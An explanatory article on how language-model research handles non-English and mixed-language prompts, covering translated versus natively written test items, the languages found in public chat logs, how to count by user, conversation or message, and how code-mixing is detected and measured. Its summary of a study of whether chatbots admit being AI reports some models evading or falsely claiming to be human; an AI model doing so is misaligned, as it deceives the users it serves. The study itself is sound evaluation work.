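# Non-English and mixed-language prompts in language model research

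## Why studies of model behavior mostly use English, and what that leaves out

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large amount of text how to continue or answer the text a person gives it. Research on model behavior examines how these programs respond to people, such as whether they refuse to help with something dangerous or what advice they give someone facing a moral dilemma. People write to chatbots in many languages and often switch languages partway through, but most of this research uses prompts written in English or translated from English.

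### How a study of model behavior works

Researchers write a set of test items, each a prompt meant to elicit the behavior they want to measure. (An item that describes a short invented situation and asks for a judgment or advice is usually called a vignette.) They send the items to one or more models, and each answer is scored by a person or by a second language model, called a model judge. The researchers turn the scores into a figure, such as the share of harmful requests that the model helped with. Finally, they make a claim about how the model behaves for its users. This claim usually covers more than the items tested, and the items seldom include deployment traffic, the messages those users actually send.

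Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, followed these steps in *RealityTest* (2026) to find out whether chatbots admit to being machines when asked. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and then asked it questions such as "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" A model judge sorted the answers into open disclosure, evasion and false claims to be human. The researchers scored each model by its disclosure rate, the share of answers in the first group, which ranged from 8 to 92 percent across 17 text models.

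Earlier tests of whether models disclose that they are AI typically used machine-generated questions in English only. The institute's team instead asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say if they suspected they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 typed and spoken replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. Only 31 percent asked outright. Others asked whether the stranger was married, or requested a video call. Even among the direct questions, phrasing accounted for 26 percent of the variation in disclosure in text, and the choice of model for 18 percent. Language accounted for 1 to 3 percent across text and speech. A claim about a model that rests on a handful of phrasings is therefore weakly supported even within one language.

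### One request, four prompts

Suppose an office worker in India wants two days off for a wedding and asks a chatbot to write the request. The wordings below are invented, and the last imitates what a user might type.

| Kind of prompt | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English item | Write a short email to my manager asking for two days off next week to attend a wedding. | |
| Translated item | अगले सप्ताह एक शादी में शामिल होने के लिए दो दिन की छुट्टी माँगते हुए मेरे प्रबंधक को एक संक्षिप्त ईमेल लिखें। | The same as the English item |
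| Natively written item | मामा के लड़के की शादी है, दो दिन की छुट्टी के लिए मैनेजर साहब को एक एप्लीकेशन लिख दीजिए। | My uncle's son is getting married, please write the manager an application for two days' leave. |
| Real user message | boss ko mail likhna hai 2 din ki chutti ke liye, cousin ki shaadi hai.. english me likh do | Have to write the boss a mail for 2 days off, cousin's wedding.. write it in English |

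A translated item is written in one language, usually English, and then a machine or a person translates it into another. The Hindi here is correct, but it uses the dictionary word प्रबंधक for "manager", where many office workers would say मैनेजर. Linguists call such traces of translation translationese. If the translator also substitutes local names, places, institutions or customs, the result is a localized item. For a natively written item, someone who uses the language in daily life writes directly in that language. In the table's example, the writer specifies which side of the family the cousin is on and asks for an "application", a familiar form for a leave request in India.

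The user's message is in romanized Hindi, typed in Latin letters instead of its own script. It is also a mixed-language message, with English words inside Hindi grammar. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one exchange, either within a message or between messages. The user also wants the answer in a different language from the question. A model could do well on the other three prompts and still get this one wrong, for example by writing the email in Hindi.

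Some studies do not fit in a single row. Fluent speakers wrote the questions in *RealityTest*, so the questions are natively written items. They are not deployment traffic, because the participants were responding to an imagined scenario in a paid survey. The scenarios were written in English, and the team translated them by machine. An author who knows French read an early version and found that it was losing the conversational tone, so the team changed its instructions to ask for what a native speaker would actually say.

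### How much of the research is in English, and why

The most direct count for safety research comes from *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. All were from venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language technology. Over that period, papers that dealt only with English rose from 6 a year to 118, while all others rose from 1 to 35. The gap grew from 5 papers a year to 83, although work that looked beyond English made up a little under a quarter of the total by the end.

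Other languages mostly receive little attention. English came up about ten times as often as Chinese, even though Chinese has many speakers and plenty of digital text. Of the English-only papers, 50.6 percent never named the language they studied, so readers can easily mistake their results for facts about the model in general. The review covers one family of conferences, so it misses safety work published elsewhere, including the AI companies' own reports.

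Open safety datasets are also mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving model safety and found that 113 (78.5 percent) were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese. One dataset covered 106 languages through automatic translation from English, and the other 143 together covered 31. Very few of the 144 datasets contained natural conversations between users and models.

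Studies of model behavior mostly use English partly because of how models are trained. Early language models learned mostly from English text, and wider coverage came later. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from a focus on English in the first version to eight supported languages in version 3.1 (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*). After this initial training, developers use post-training to teach the model how to respond to people, partly with example conversations. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) labeled the language of every conversation in two large open collections of these examples. Tulu was 95.4 percent English, with Russian next at 1.5 percent and Chinese at 1.1 percent. SmolTalk was 99.3 percent English.

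Those shares may be inaccurate, because a language model assigned the labels. About 10 percent of Tulu comes from Aya, a multilingual source, which seems inconsistent with less than 5 percent of Tulu being in languages other than English. Most companies also keep their post-training data private, so outsiders can't tell whether the leading chatbots are trained on a similar mix. Still, if most of the conversations that shape a model's behavior are in English, its developers will most naturally check that behavior in English.

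Another likely reason is that many researchers work in English. Around half of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed were hand-written, mostly by the people who published them, and people tend to write test items in the language they work in. The five universities and nonprofits with the most datasets are all American, as are four of the top five companies (the exception is Alibaba). This evidence is indirect, since an affiliation does not reveal what someone speaks at home. But even *RealityTest*, a careful multilingual study, was limited by the languages its researchers spoke. The two people who labeled questions by hand were native English speakers, and French was the only translation of the survey that an author checked directly.

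The last reason is convenience. An English test already has questions, scoring rules and results from earlier models, and translating it costs far less than having people write a new one in each language. The usual example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. OpenAI released a multilingual version in 2024, and its Chinese part has the same 14,042 questions as the English original. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) calls translated tests the "de facto standard" for measuring what models can do across languages.

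That seems to clash with a finding by Wu and colleagues, who looked at 2,024 papers with non-English tests and found that 61.4 percent of the tests were not translated at all. Both can be true. Their count takes in everything published, used or not, including tests for a single language. Someone who wants to compare one model across thirty languages needs the same questions in all thirty, and that nearly always means a translation. (English was the most frequent language in their collection too, even though they had excluded tests that were only in English.)

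### Two questions, and the items that suit them

A multilingual study can test whether a model treats the same content alike in two languages. It can also examine what speakers of a language receive when they use the model. The two questions require different test items.

To test whether a model treats languages equally, a researcher should change only the language, and the obvious way to do that is to pair an English item with a careful translation. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with questionnaire items about the stigma of mental illness, given to two models in English and Chinese. The researchers translated the items by hand, checked them by translating them back, and ran each item 100 times per language. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude in six languages, a professional translator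 kept the level of formality steady and the number of content words roughly equal. Natively written items would undermine this design, because two authors writing in two languages produce two different requests, and any difference in the answers could come from the requests rather than from the language.

Even basic measurements require texts with the same content when comparing languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares ways of scoring how well a model predicts text, using 50 small models that were each trained on one language from translations of the same material. Chinese ranked last when scores were calculated per character or per byte, largely because written Chinese fits the same sentence into fewer characters and bytes. Only the total score over sentences with equivalent meaning showed no significant link to the length of the text.

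Natively written items and real messages are most useful for studying the quality of the answers speakers receive. If the model writes the office worker a worse email than it writes for the English item, she has been badly served, whatever the cause. That result would not prove unequal treatment of the same content, because her message differs from the English one in script, tone and detail as well as language. Identical answers to the English item and its Hindi translation would be good evidence of equal treatment, but they would not show how the model responds when she types her own message.

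How well a translated question can replace a native one depends on its content. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, for seven pairings in all. They compared how the two tests in each pairing ranked the models, using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order. Agreement reached 0.89 when the native test covered a shared school curriculum and fell to 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events.

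Strong models tend to do well on any test, so agreement between translated and native scores proves little by itself. The researchers therefore checked whether the translated score still helped predict the native one after they accounted for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. It clearly did in four pairings, including one with Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, and the result was marginal in two others. They found no significant help for the Swedish facts, but that was also the only test with open-ended answers, which may be part of the reason. These tests all measure knowledge, so the experiment does not settle whether behavior follows the same pattern. It seems likely that it does, with translation working better for requests people make everywhere than for those tied to a place.

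*CulturALL* (2026) is a set of culturally grounded tasks in 14 languages. When researchers translated its native prompts into English, accuracy fell to 36.4 percent, 8.08 percent lower than with the originals, even though English is usually a model's best language. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies of languages with little digital text for training and testing models. They concluded that translated English tests do not sufficiently represent harms with local cultural roots. They cite a model that, in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people, a danger that a test translated from an English list would have missed because the list would not have included those products.

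Test items written directly in a language may still not match what its speakers send to AI. In *RealityTest*, only 13 percent of the Hindi participants said they mainly used Hindi with AI.

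## Finding out which languages users write in

Knowing which languages users write in helps researchers decide which ones to include in a study across languages, but nobody publishes a full record. AI companies hold most user conversations and release only summaries. Outside researchers can read only conversations from free research sites and from links that users chose to make public, and the people who wrote them are not typical users.

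### What OpenAI counts

Over half of active ChatGPT users on individual plans now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026). After English, the leading languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. An active user here is an adult who sent at least one message in the seven days before the month began.

OpenAI counts each user once, under the language they used in the most messages. A woman in Mumbai who sends 40 messages in English, 35 in Hindi and 25 in Marathi would count as an English user, although 60 of her 100 messages are in other languages. The rule works for counting people by main language, but it doesn't show how many of them use more than one.

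The figure also covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. OpenAI warns in the notes to its *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage statistics, that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent, probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI also does not operate in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, so Chinese and Russian are probably much rarer on ChatGPT than among chatbot users worldwide.

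A language with a small share of users can still have many of them. OpenAI found that, among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest relative growth in their share of users since July 2023. A researcher who picked languages from the top of a ranking by share of users would probably miss all three.

OpenAI does not release the messages themselves. Its downloadable statistics come from automatic labels on a sample of 100,000 messages a month. Its guide to version 1.0 lists shares by topic, age group, type of plan and other categories, but not by language. The June figure can help a researcher choose languages, but seeing how people phrase requests in them requires logs that include the text.

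### Three public logs and who is in them

Researchers most often use WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareChat. All three contain real conversations in dozens of languages, and each attracts users in a different way.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the dataset in *WILDCHAT* by offering free access to the models behind ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and publish the conversations. Users did not need an account. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, the team gathered about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, which identify internet connections and which researchers use as a rough stand-in for people. They labeled the language of each turn, meaning one user message and the reply. English made up 52.94 percent of turns, Chinese 13.38 percent and Russian 11.61 percent. Spanish, the most common language after English on ChatGPT itself, made up only 2.66 percent.

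WildChat probably contains so much Chinese and Russian because its free site let people in China and Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, use it without registering. A quarter of the dataset's IP addresses were in those two countries. Zhao and colleagues point to other skews. They expect that most users had some connection to the IT world, because the service was hosted on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Links to the site also circulated on Reddit.

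LMSYS-Chat-1M has much more English. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the dataset in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side, again without registering. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) reports that 777,453 of the conversations are labeled as English. The next most common languages are Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

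The site's creators say it mostly drew hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The models may also have affected which languages people used. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small model from the same group. A visitor who got a clumsy answer in Hindi had good reason to switch to English or leave, and either would raise the English share. If that happened often, more people would have liked to write in another language than the log shows.

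*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes its conversations from chatbot services rather than research websites. These services let users create a public link to a conversation, and the team searched the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, for such links. They collected 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. English accounts for 61.8 percent of the conversations and Japanese for 18.0 percent, and no other language reaches 3 percent.

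Japanese makes up nearly a fifth of ShareChat, but its share of chatbot use overall could be different. A conversation is in ShareChat only if someone thought it worth sharing, the link appeared on a public page, and the Internet Archive saved it. Any of those steps could have raised the share of Japanese, and researchers can't separate their effects using the collection alone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection, and that ChatGPT supplies over 70 percent of the conversations and Claude under 1 percent. They describe their mix of languages as more balanced than that of earlier datasets, which seems inconsistent with WildChat's lower share of English.

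The number of languages in a log is even less informative than the shares. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues list 65 for the same log. The two teams used different language detectors, and for WildChat Zhao's team counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts. Without a minimum of that kind, a handful of mislabeled messages can add a language that nobody wrote. (Detectors have particular trouble with messages that mix languages.)

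### Other products, other mixes

The mix of languages also varies by product. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection in which people used chatbots that search the web, 56.4 percent of prompts were in English, 11.4 percent in Russian and 6.8 percent in Chinese. The English share is about 20 percentage points lower than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although both logs come from sites for comparing models. The later date, the search feature and different users could all have contributed.

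Developers' traffic has a larger share of English than any of these. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from software to many companies' models, and *State of AI* (2026) reports that 82.87 percent of its tokens were in English and 4.95 percent in Simplified Chinese. Tokens are the short pieces that a model splits text into. Counting them gives a long document more weight than a short question, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

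*Prompts in the Wild* (2026) covers prompts that programmers wrote into their code. Of those with an identifiable language, 84.66 percent were in English. These prompts are often templates. A programmer in Seoul might write the instructions once in English, and the program would then send them thousands of times, each time with a different customer's question in Korean. A count of templates is therefore a good guide to the language of the instructions but provides little information about the languages customers use.

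| Traffic | English share | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans | Under 50% | Users | June 2026 |
| WildChat | 52.9% | Turns | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| Search Arena | 56.4% | Prompts | Published 2025 |
| ShareChat | 61.8% | Conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 77.7% | Conversations | April to August 2023 |
| OpenRouter | 82.9% | Tokens | Published January 2026 |

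Any two rows differ in more than one respect, so the table can't support a claim such as "English is declining". The ChatGPT row has the latest date and the least English, but it is also the only row that counts people.

### Are internet users the right comparison?

Whether a log contains too much English depends on what it is compared with. In September 2026, *Whose Facts Count* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) compared the languages in a random sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M with those of the world's internet users. English accounted for 76.3 percent of the sample and an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users, while Chinese accounted for 1.8 percent and 19.4 percent. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each.

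The sample reflects the full log well. English makes up 77.7 percent of the full log, and the 1.4-point difference is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 600 conversations.

The comparison figure is weaker. Zahra and colleagues credit it to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but their percentages for English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian are identical to those in Internet World Stats' *Internet World Users by Language* (2020). That web page gives estimates for March 2020 and names the agency as one of several sources, so the estimates were three years old when the conversations took place. Internet World Stats also assigns each person only one language, so that the totals add up to the world's population. It would count a bilingual nurse in Nairobi under either English or Swahili, regardless of which she uses with a chatbot. The assigned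 language often differs from the one a person types, as it did for most of the Hindi participants in *RealityTest*.

Internet users are the right comparison group for only some questions, however accurately they are counted. Zahra and colleagues are concerned with Chatbot Arena, the part of the site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, because companies and buyers treat the resulting rankings as a measure of quality for everyone. If a ranking is meant to represent everyone online, its voters can fairly be compared with all internet users, and perhaps also with people who aren't online yet. For a researcher who wants to know whether LMSYS-Chat-1M resembles ordinary chatbot use, chatbot users are the better comparison. OpenAI's figure is the closest available, though it comes from one company and dates from three years later.

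With that comparison, the gap shrinks from 50 points to closer to 30, and part of the remaining gap could come from comparing a share of conversations to a share of users. But the gap doesn't disappear. Arabic is among the three leading languages after English on ChatGPT, and one conversation in 600 is far too few to study how Arabic speakers write. The auditors expected a different baseline to change the size of the gap but not its direction, and they seem to be right.

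The audit concludes that the Arena rankings reflect what English-speaking early adopters prefer, but this needs more support. The log it sampled also includes ordinary chats with a single model, and Zheng and colleagues released the log without any votes. Voters may have written in much the same languages as other visitors, but the audit did not test this.

### Users, conversations and messages

Whether a study counts users, conversations or messages can change the result more than which log it uses. For example, a chatbot might have 100 users, of whom 45 write in English and 55 in other languages. Those who write in English send 30 messages each, in conversations that average five user messages. The others send 10 each, in conversations that average two.

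| Unit | English | Other languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Conversations | 270 | 275 | 50% |
| Messages | 1,350 | 550 | 71% |

All three percentages are correct. One team could truthfully report that most users write in languages other than English, and another that seven in ten messages are in English. Readers who saw only those two claims would think one team had made a mistake.

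In LMSYS-Chat-1M, counting user messages instead of conversations changes the English share only slightly, though the difference may be large in other logs of real traffic. Conversations labeled English make up 77.7 percent of the total and contain 1,498,473 of roughly 2.02 million user messages, or 74 percent, so they had slightly fewer user messages on average than the other conversations. Zhao and colleagues labeled individual turns in the same log and found that 78.00 percent were English, so changing the labeling method affected the result about as much as changing the unit.

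English probably accounts for a larger share of ChatGPT's messages than of its users. OpenAI found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and that the number of users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. If newer users are more likely to write in other languages, people who write in those languages will tend to send fewer messages for now. This is an inference, and checking it would require the number of messages per user in each language.

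Counting by conversation and counting by user give different results mainly because of heavy users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that fiction made up 34 percent of WildChat conversations, but only 7.1 percent when the sample was limited to one conversation per user. A few heavy users writing in Russian, for example, could inflate that language's share in the same way.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found this kind of concentration in a larger release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025. They removed 3,099 IP addresses that looked like shared networks or had an extreme number of conversations. These were fewer than 1 in 500 addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. In the later months, they also found many prompts that repeated the same wording around a different piece of text each time, for tasks such as translation. These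 prompts look automated, so Hicke and Tomlinson based their main results on conversations from before September 2024.

They then compared WildChat with a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users, and found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones. The Copilot data came only from the English-language interface, so the comparison cannot show whether WildChat's mix of languages is also unusual.

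When cleaning their data, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped any IP address with more than three languages as a likely shared network. That makes sense for following individuals over time, but a study of languages that borrows their method should change this step, because it could also remove people who write in four languages or people whose short messages the detector mislabeled.

Some chat logs don't let researchers count by user. WildChat includes scrambled IP addresses, which allow a rough count by user. The public version of LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, so researchers can count only conversations and messages. ShareChat covers five services but has a count of users only for Perplexity.

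### Choosing and reporting a figure

The right unit to count depends on the claim. To say how many people might get worse treatment in their own language, a researcher needs to count users. Messages are the better unit for claims about what a model typically receives or what a safety monitor has to read, and conversations suit studies of multi-turn exchanges. Counting by a second unit is also worthwhile wherever the log allows it, because a large gap between the two results is a sign that a few heavy users dominate.

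Which source to use depends on what the figure is for. Suppose a team wants to study the advice that chatbots give to Arabic speakers. OpenAI's figures are a good reason to include Arabic, since they cover a mainstream product and count people, but they contain no messages. The team could get messages from WildChat, taking one conversation per IP address so that no single person dominates and removing prompts that repeat a template. They would still have to say that WildChat's users are more technical than most. If a second log with different kinds of users shows similar results, the team can be more confident in them.

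The period a log covers also matters. The full LMSYS-Chat-1M log covers five months of 2023, when the models and their users were very different from today's. Old messages can still show how people phrase things, but they are poor evidence of how common a language is now. If a log runs for years, the team should calculate each language's share for each month before combining them, because a burst of automated requests can distort the total.

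A sentence that reports a language's share of use should include the unit, the source and the period, so that readers can check the figure and compare it with others. For example, "English accounted for 52.94 percent of turns in WildChat, a free research service, between April 2023 and April 2024" gives all three, which "About half of chatbot use is in English" leaves out.

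## Detecting and counting mixed-language messages

The public chat logs attach one language label to each turn or conversation, so a message that is half Hindi and half English is counted as one or the other. To measure how often people mix languages, researchers must decide what counts as mixing and then examine the messages themselves.

### What counts as mixing

A careless count can lump together several different habits. The table gives invented examples from a Hindi speaker.

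| Pattern | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing within a sentence | Priya ko report ka draft kal subah tak bhejna please | Please send Priya the draft of the report by tomorrow morning |
| Mixing between sentences | Mujhe neend nahi aa rahi. What should I do? | I can't sleep. What should I do? |
| Turn-to-turn switch | "What are the symptoms of dengue?" and, in the next message, "Isme kya khana chahiye?" | The follow-up asks what to eat with dengue |
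| Romanized text | Mujhe neend nahi aa rahi | I can't sleep |
| Instruction about a pasted text | "Iska matlab samjhao:" above a paragraph from an English rental contract | Explain what this means |

Each dengue question is in a single language, so a count of mixed messages misses the change of language between them. It can be detected only by comparing consecutive messages. The romanized sentence is entirely in Hindi, so it isn't mixed. Romanization is easy to confuse with mixing because the two often occur together. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed text, describes writing one language in another's script as a dominant feature of mixing online.

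The message with the rental contract contains two languages, but the user wrote only the Hindi part. *OLA* (2026), a study of which language chatbots answer in, identifies such requests as a recurring pattern among multilingual users. One example is a question in Korean asking whether an AI wrote an English passage. Researchers studying how people write should exclude the pasted text before counting, but those studying whether the model replies in the right language need to keep it.

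Mixing within a sentence also comes in degrees. It can happen inside a single word, as in the German *gedownloadet*, which puts a German past-tense form around the English "download". *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, 2020) graded Hindi-English messages by how much of the less-used language they contained: none, a tag or set phrase such as *theek hai* ("okay"), single words, or whole phrases. Tags got the lowest grade above zero because even people who can't speak a language use them.

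### How software identifies a language

An automatic language identification program learns which short sequences of letters are common in each language by training on a large collection of texts labeled by language. For example, *sch* and *ung* are typical of German, and *ção* of Portuguese. The program then scores a new message for each language it covers and returns the language with the highest score, usually with a probability.

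This works well for a paragraph in standard spelling, but chat messages are often short and informal. "No" is a word in English, Spanish and Italian. Romanized Hindi has no fixed spelling, so the word for "not" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nhi*. A program trained only on Hindi in its own script has no examples of these spellings.

A language identification program can't return a language it doesn't cover. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Bilingual* with Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole. A widely used tool, langid.py, doesn't include Papiamentu, so it would assign every Papiamentu message to another language. A newer tool, GlotLID, covers more than 1,600 languages, including Papiamentu, but its standard output doesn't show whether a message contains more than one language.

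Giving each message a single label hides mixing even when the label is right. The program would probably label the message about Priya's draft as Hindi, leaving its English words out of the count. The probability is little help, because "60 percent Hindi" measures the program's confidence in the label, not how much of the message is Hindi. A short or misspelled message written entirely in one language can get the same score.

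One way to detect mixed-language messages is to label the language of each word. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025) used a program to mark every word as English or Spanish. It counted an utterance as mixed if it had at least one word of each language, and put ambiguous short replies such as "ok" in a separate class.

A program that labels the language of each word can be very accurate and still miscount mixed messages, because one wrong label can make a message in a single language look mixed. If a program labels 99 percent of words correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels every word correctly in a 20-word Spanish message is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. It would therefore wrongly count about 18 percent of such messages as mixed. In practice, errors cluster on certain words, so the real figure would differ.

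Other methods don't label every word. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 code-switching studies, describes one called MaskLID. It works in rounds, identifying the main language of a text, hiding the parts that indicate it, and then identifying the language of what remains. Bush and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, for the main language of each message and any others in it, then corrected the labels by hand.

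### Measuring how mixed a message is

Once every word has a label, researchers can calculate the code-mixing index:

100 × (1 − words in the main language / words that belong to any language)

The message about Priya's draft has ten words. Six are Hindi (*ko*, *ka*, *kal*, *subah*, *tak*, *bhejna*), three are English (*report*, *draft*, *please*) and one is a name. The name belongs to no language, so the score excludes it. Hindi makes up six of the remaining nine words, which gives a score of 100 × (1 − 6/9) = 33.3. Including the name would raise the score to 40. A message in one language scores 0, and a message in two languages scores at most 50, when its words are evenly split.

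Counts of mixed-language messages need to exclude code and formulas as well as names. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), which looks for switches between Chinese and English in models' reasoning, excludes formulas and other content that people write the same way in any language. Without a similar exclusion for user messages, a Chinese message containing pasted code could be counted as mixed-language.

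Borrowed words are harder to label. Hindi speakers use "report" so often that it is arguably a Hindi word by now. If the person labeling the message agrees, the message has seven Hindi words and two English ones, and the index falls to 22.2. Counting "draft" and "please" as Hindi too would bring it down to 0. Bawa and colleagues did not count borrowed words as mixing, such as "school", which is at least as common in Hindi as its translation *vidyalaya*. A team that made the opposite choice would find more mixing in the same messages, so a study should publish its rule along with some difficult cases.

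Word order also doesn't affect the index. "Priya kal subah ghar aa rahi hai, buy some milk" (Priya is coming home tomorrow morning, buy some milk) has the same counts as the message about the draft and also scores 33.3. A count of switches distinguishes the two, because this message changes language once and the message about the draft changes five times.

Averaging the index over a whole log loses even more information. If 2 messages in 100 score 33.3 and the others score 0, the average is 0.67, which could also result from a little mixing in many messages. Reporting the share of mixed messages and the average index among only those messages is clearer.

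### Why rare mixing is hard to count

Suppose 2 percent of the messages in a log are mixed. A detector finds 80 percent of them, and it wrongly flags 3 percent of the messages that are in one language. For 10,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged as mixed | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed messages | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Messages in one language | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

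The detector flags 4.5 percent of messages as mixed, more than double the true share, and about two thirds of those flags are wrong. This happens because single-language messages are so common that the 3 percent it wrongly flags outnumber all the mixed messages. On a forum where 30 percent of messages are mixed, only about 8 percent of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

A team that knows the two error rates can correct the total by subtracting the false-flag rate from the reported share, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-flag rate: (4.54 − 3) / (80 − 3) = 0.02, or 2 percent. The result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the team assumed a rate of 2 percent instead of 3, the estimate would rise to 3.3 percent, and with 4 percent it would fall to 0.7 percent. The error rates therefore have to be measured on messages like those in the log, because rates measured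 on news articles or tweets could easily be off by a percentage point.

False positives are also a practical problem. *CS-YODAS* (2026), a collection of code-switched speech that researchers mined from everyday recordings, has an estimated precision of 70 percent, so about three in ten of its finds are wrong. The inserted language was English in 85.6 percent of the data. In 27.6 percent of the Arabic data, however, it was another language, so a detector that looked only for English would miss many Arabic cases.

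### Students in Curaçao and Aruba

The most detailed count of mixing with recent chatbots comes from Bush and colleagues. They worked in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole in daily life. The creole is spelled Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, and the researchers combined the two as Papiamentu/o. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

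Each of 42 university students had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, first about their studies and career plans and then about local food and culture. Depending on the session, the chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 (18 students) or Llama 4 Maverick (24 students). The students could write in any language and switch at any time. The researchers counted a switch when the main language of a message differed from that of the student's previous message.

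| | GPT-5.5, university | GPT-5.5, culture | Llama 4, university | Llama 4, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who switched at least once | 28% | 67% | 54% | 42% |
| Messages in Dutch or English | 91.9% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| Messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 2.8% | 22.4% | 23.9% | 24.5% |

Mixed-language messages were much rarer, making up between 1.6 and 3.2 percent of student messages in each of the four groups, or 13 of 479 overall. Twelve combined English with another language. In the thirteenth, a student who hoped to teach and later run a school wrote in Papiamentu but used the Dutch words for "policy" and "education inspection".

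The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the switching figures count people and the mixing figures count messages. About 40 of the 84 conversations contained a switch and at most 13 contained a mixed message, which is still a ratio of about three to one. "Mixed" was also one of the language labels, so a mixed message after an English one may have counted as a switch. With only 13 mixed messages among 42 students, two or three people who often mixed languages could have doubled the rate.

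When the students talked about food and culture, the share of messages in their local languages, Papiamentu/o or Spanish, rose from 15 to 24 percent on average, but chance could explain a rise of that size in a group this small. The change was statistically significant only among students who used GPT-5.5.

A comparison group of 20 international students at an English-language medical school in Curaçao showed a similar pattern. Their share of English fell from 99.0 percent in the university conversation to 87.1 percent in the cultural one, where some wrote in Urdu, Punjabi or Spanish. This supports the idea that the topic affects which language people use, but both groups discussed culture second. By then they had seen how the chatbot worked, and some may have felt freer to try another language.

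The study's design probably affected how much students switched languages. The chatbot opened every conversation in English, which gave students a reason to answer in English. It was also told to reply entirely in the language of the latest message, so it was not supposed to mix languages itself. The researchers included this instruction because models often choose the wrong language when they have to guess, and because the researchers wanted any switching to come from the students. A product without the instruction might produce more switches, or different ones.

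The chatbot didn't always reply in the student's language. One student wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish and answered "Speak Papiamentu!" in English. Under the study's definition, this counts as a switch into English, although the student was asking for Papiamentu.

The researchers did not assign the two models at random, so the differences between the GPT-5.5 and Llama columns could come from the students rather than the models. Of the 64 people who started the first conversation, 22 did not finish the study. The chatbot had to end every turn with a question, which explains most of the finding that 89 to 97 percent of switches came right after a new question.

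The survey results may explain why the students didn't switch languages more. Two thirds said they mainly used English with AI, although 74 percent spoke mostly Papiamentu/o with their families and 83 percent with their friends. Students more familiar with AI also switched less. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users have learned that English gets better answers. If so, chat logs show which languages people expect to work well with AI, and a low rate of mixing there doesn't mean they rarely mix languages elsewhere.

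Few other studies follow people who have more than two languages to choose from. Bush and colleagues note that a third or fourth language, if it appears in the research at all, is secondary to a dominant pair. On this point they cite *When Generative AI Mixes Languages*, a five-page paper by Dedema, Goh and Zhang on multilingual users' code-switching with language models, from the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction.

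### When the chatbot mixes too

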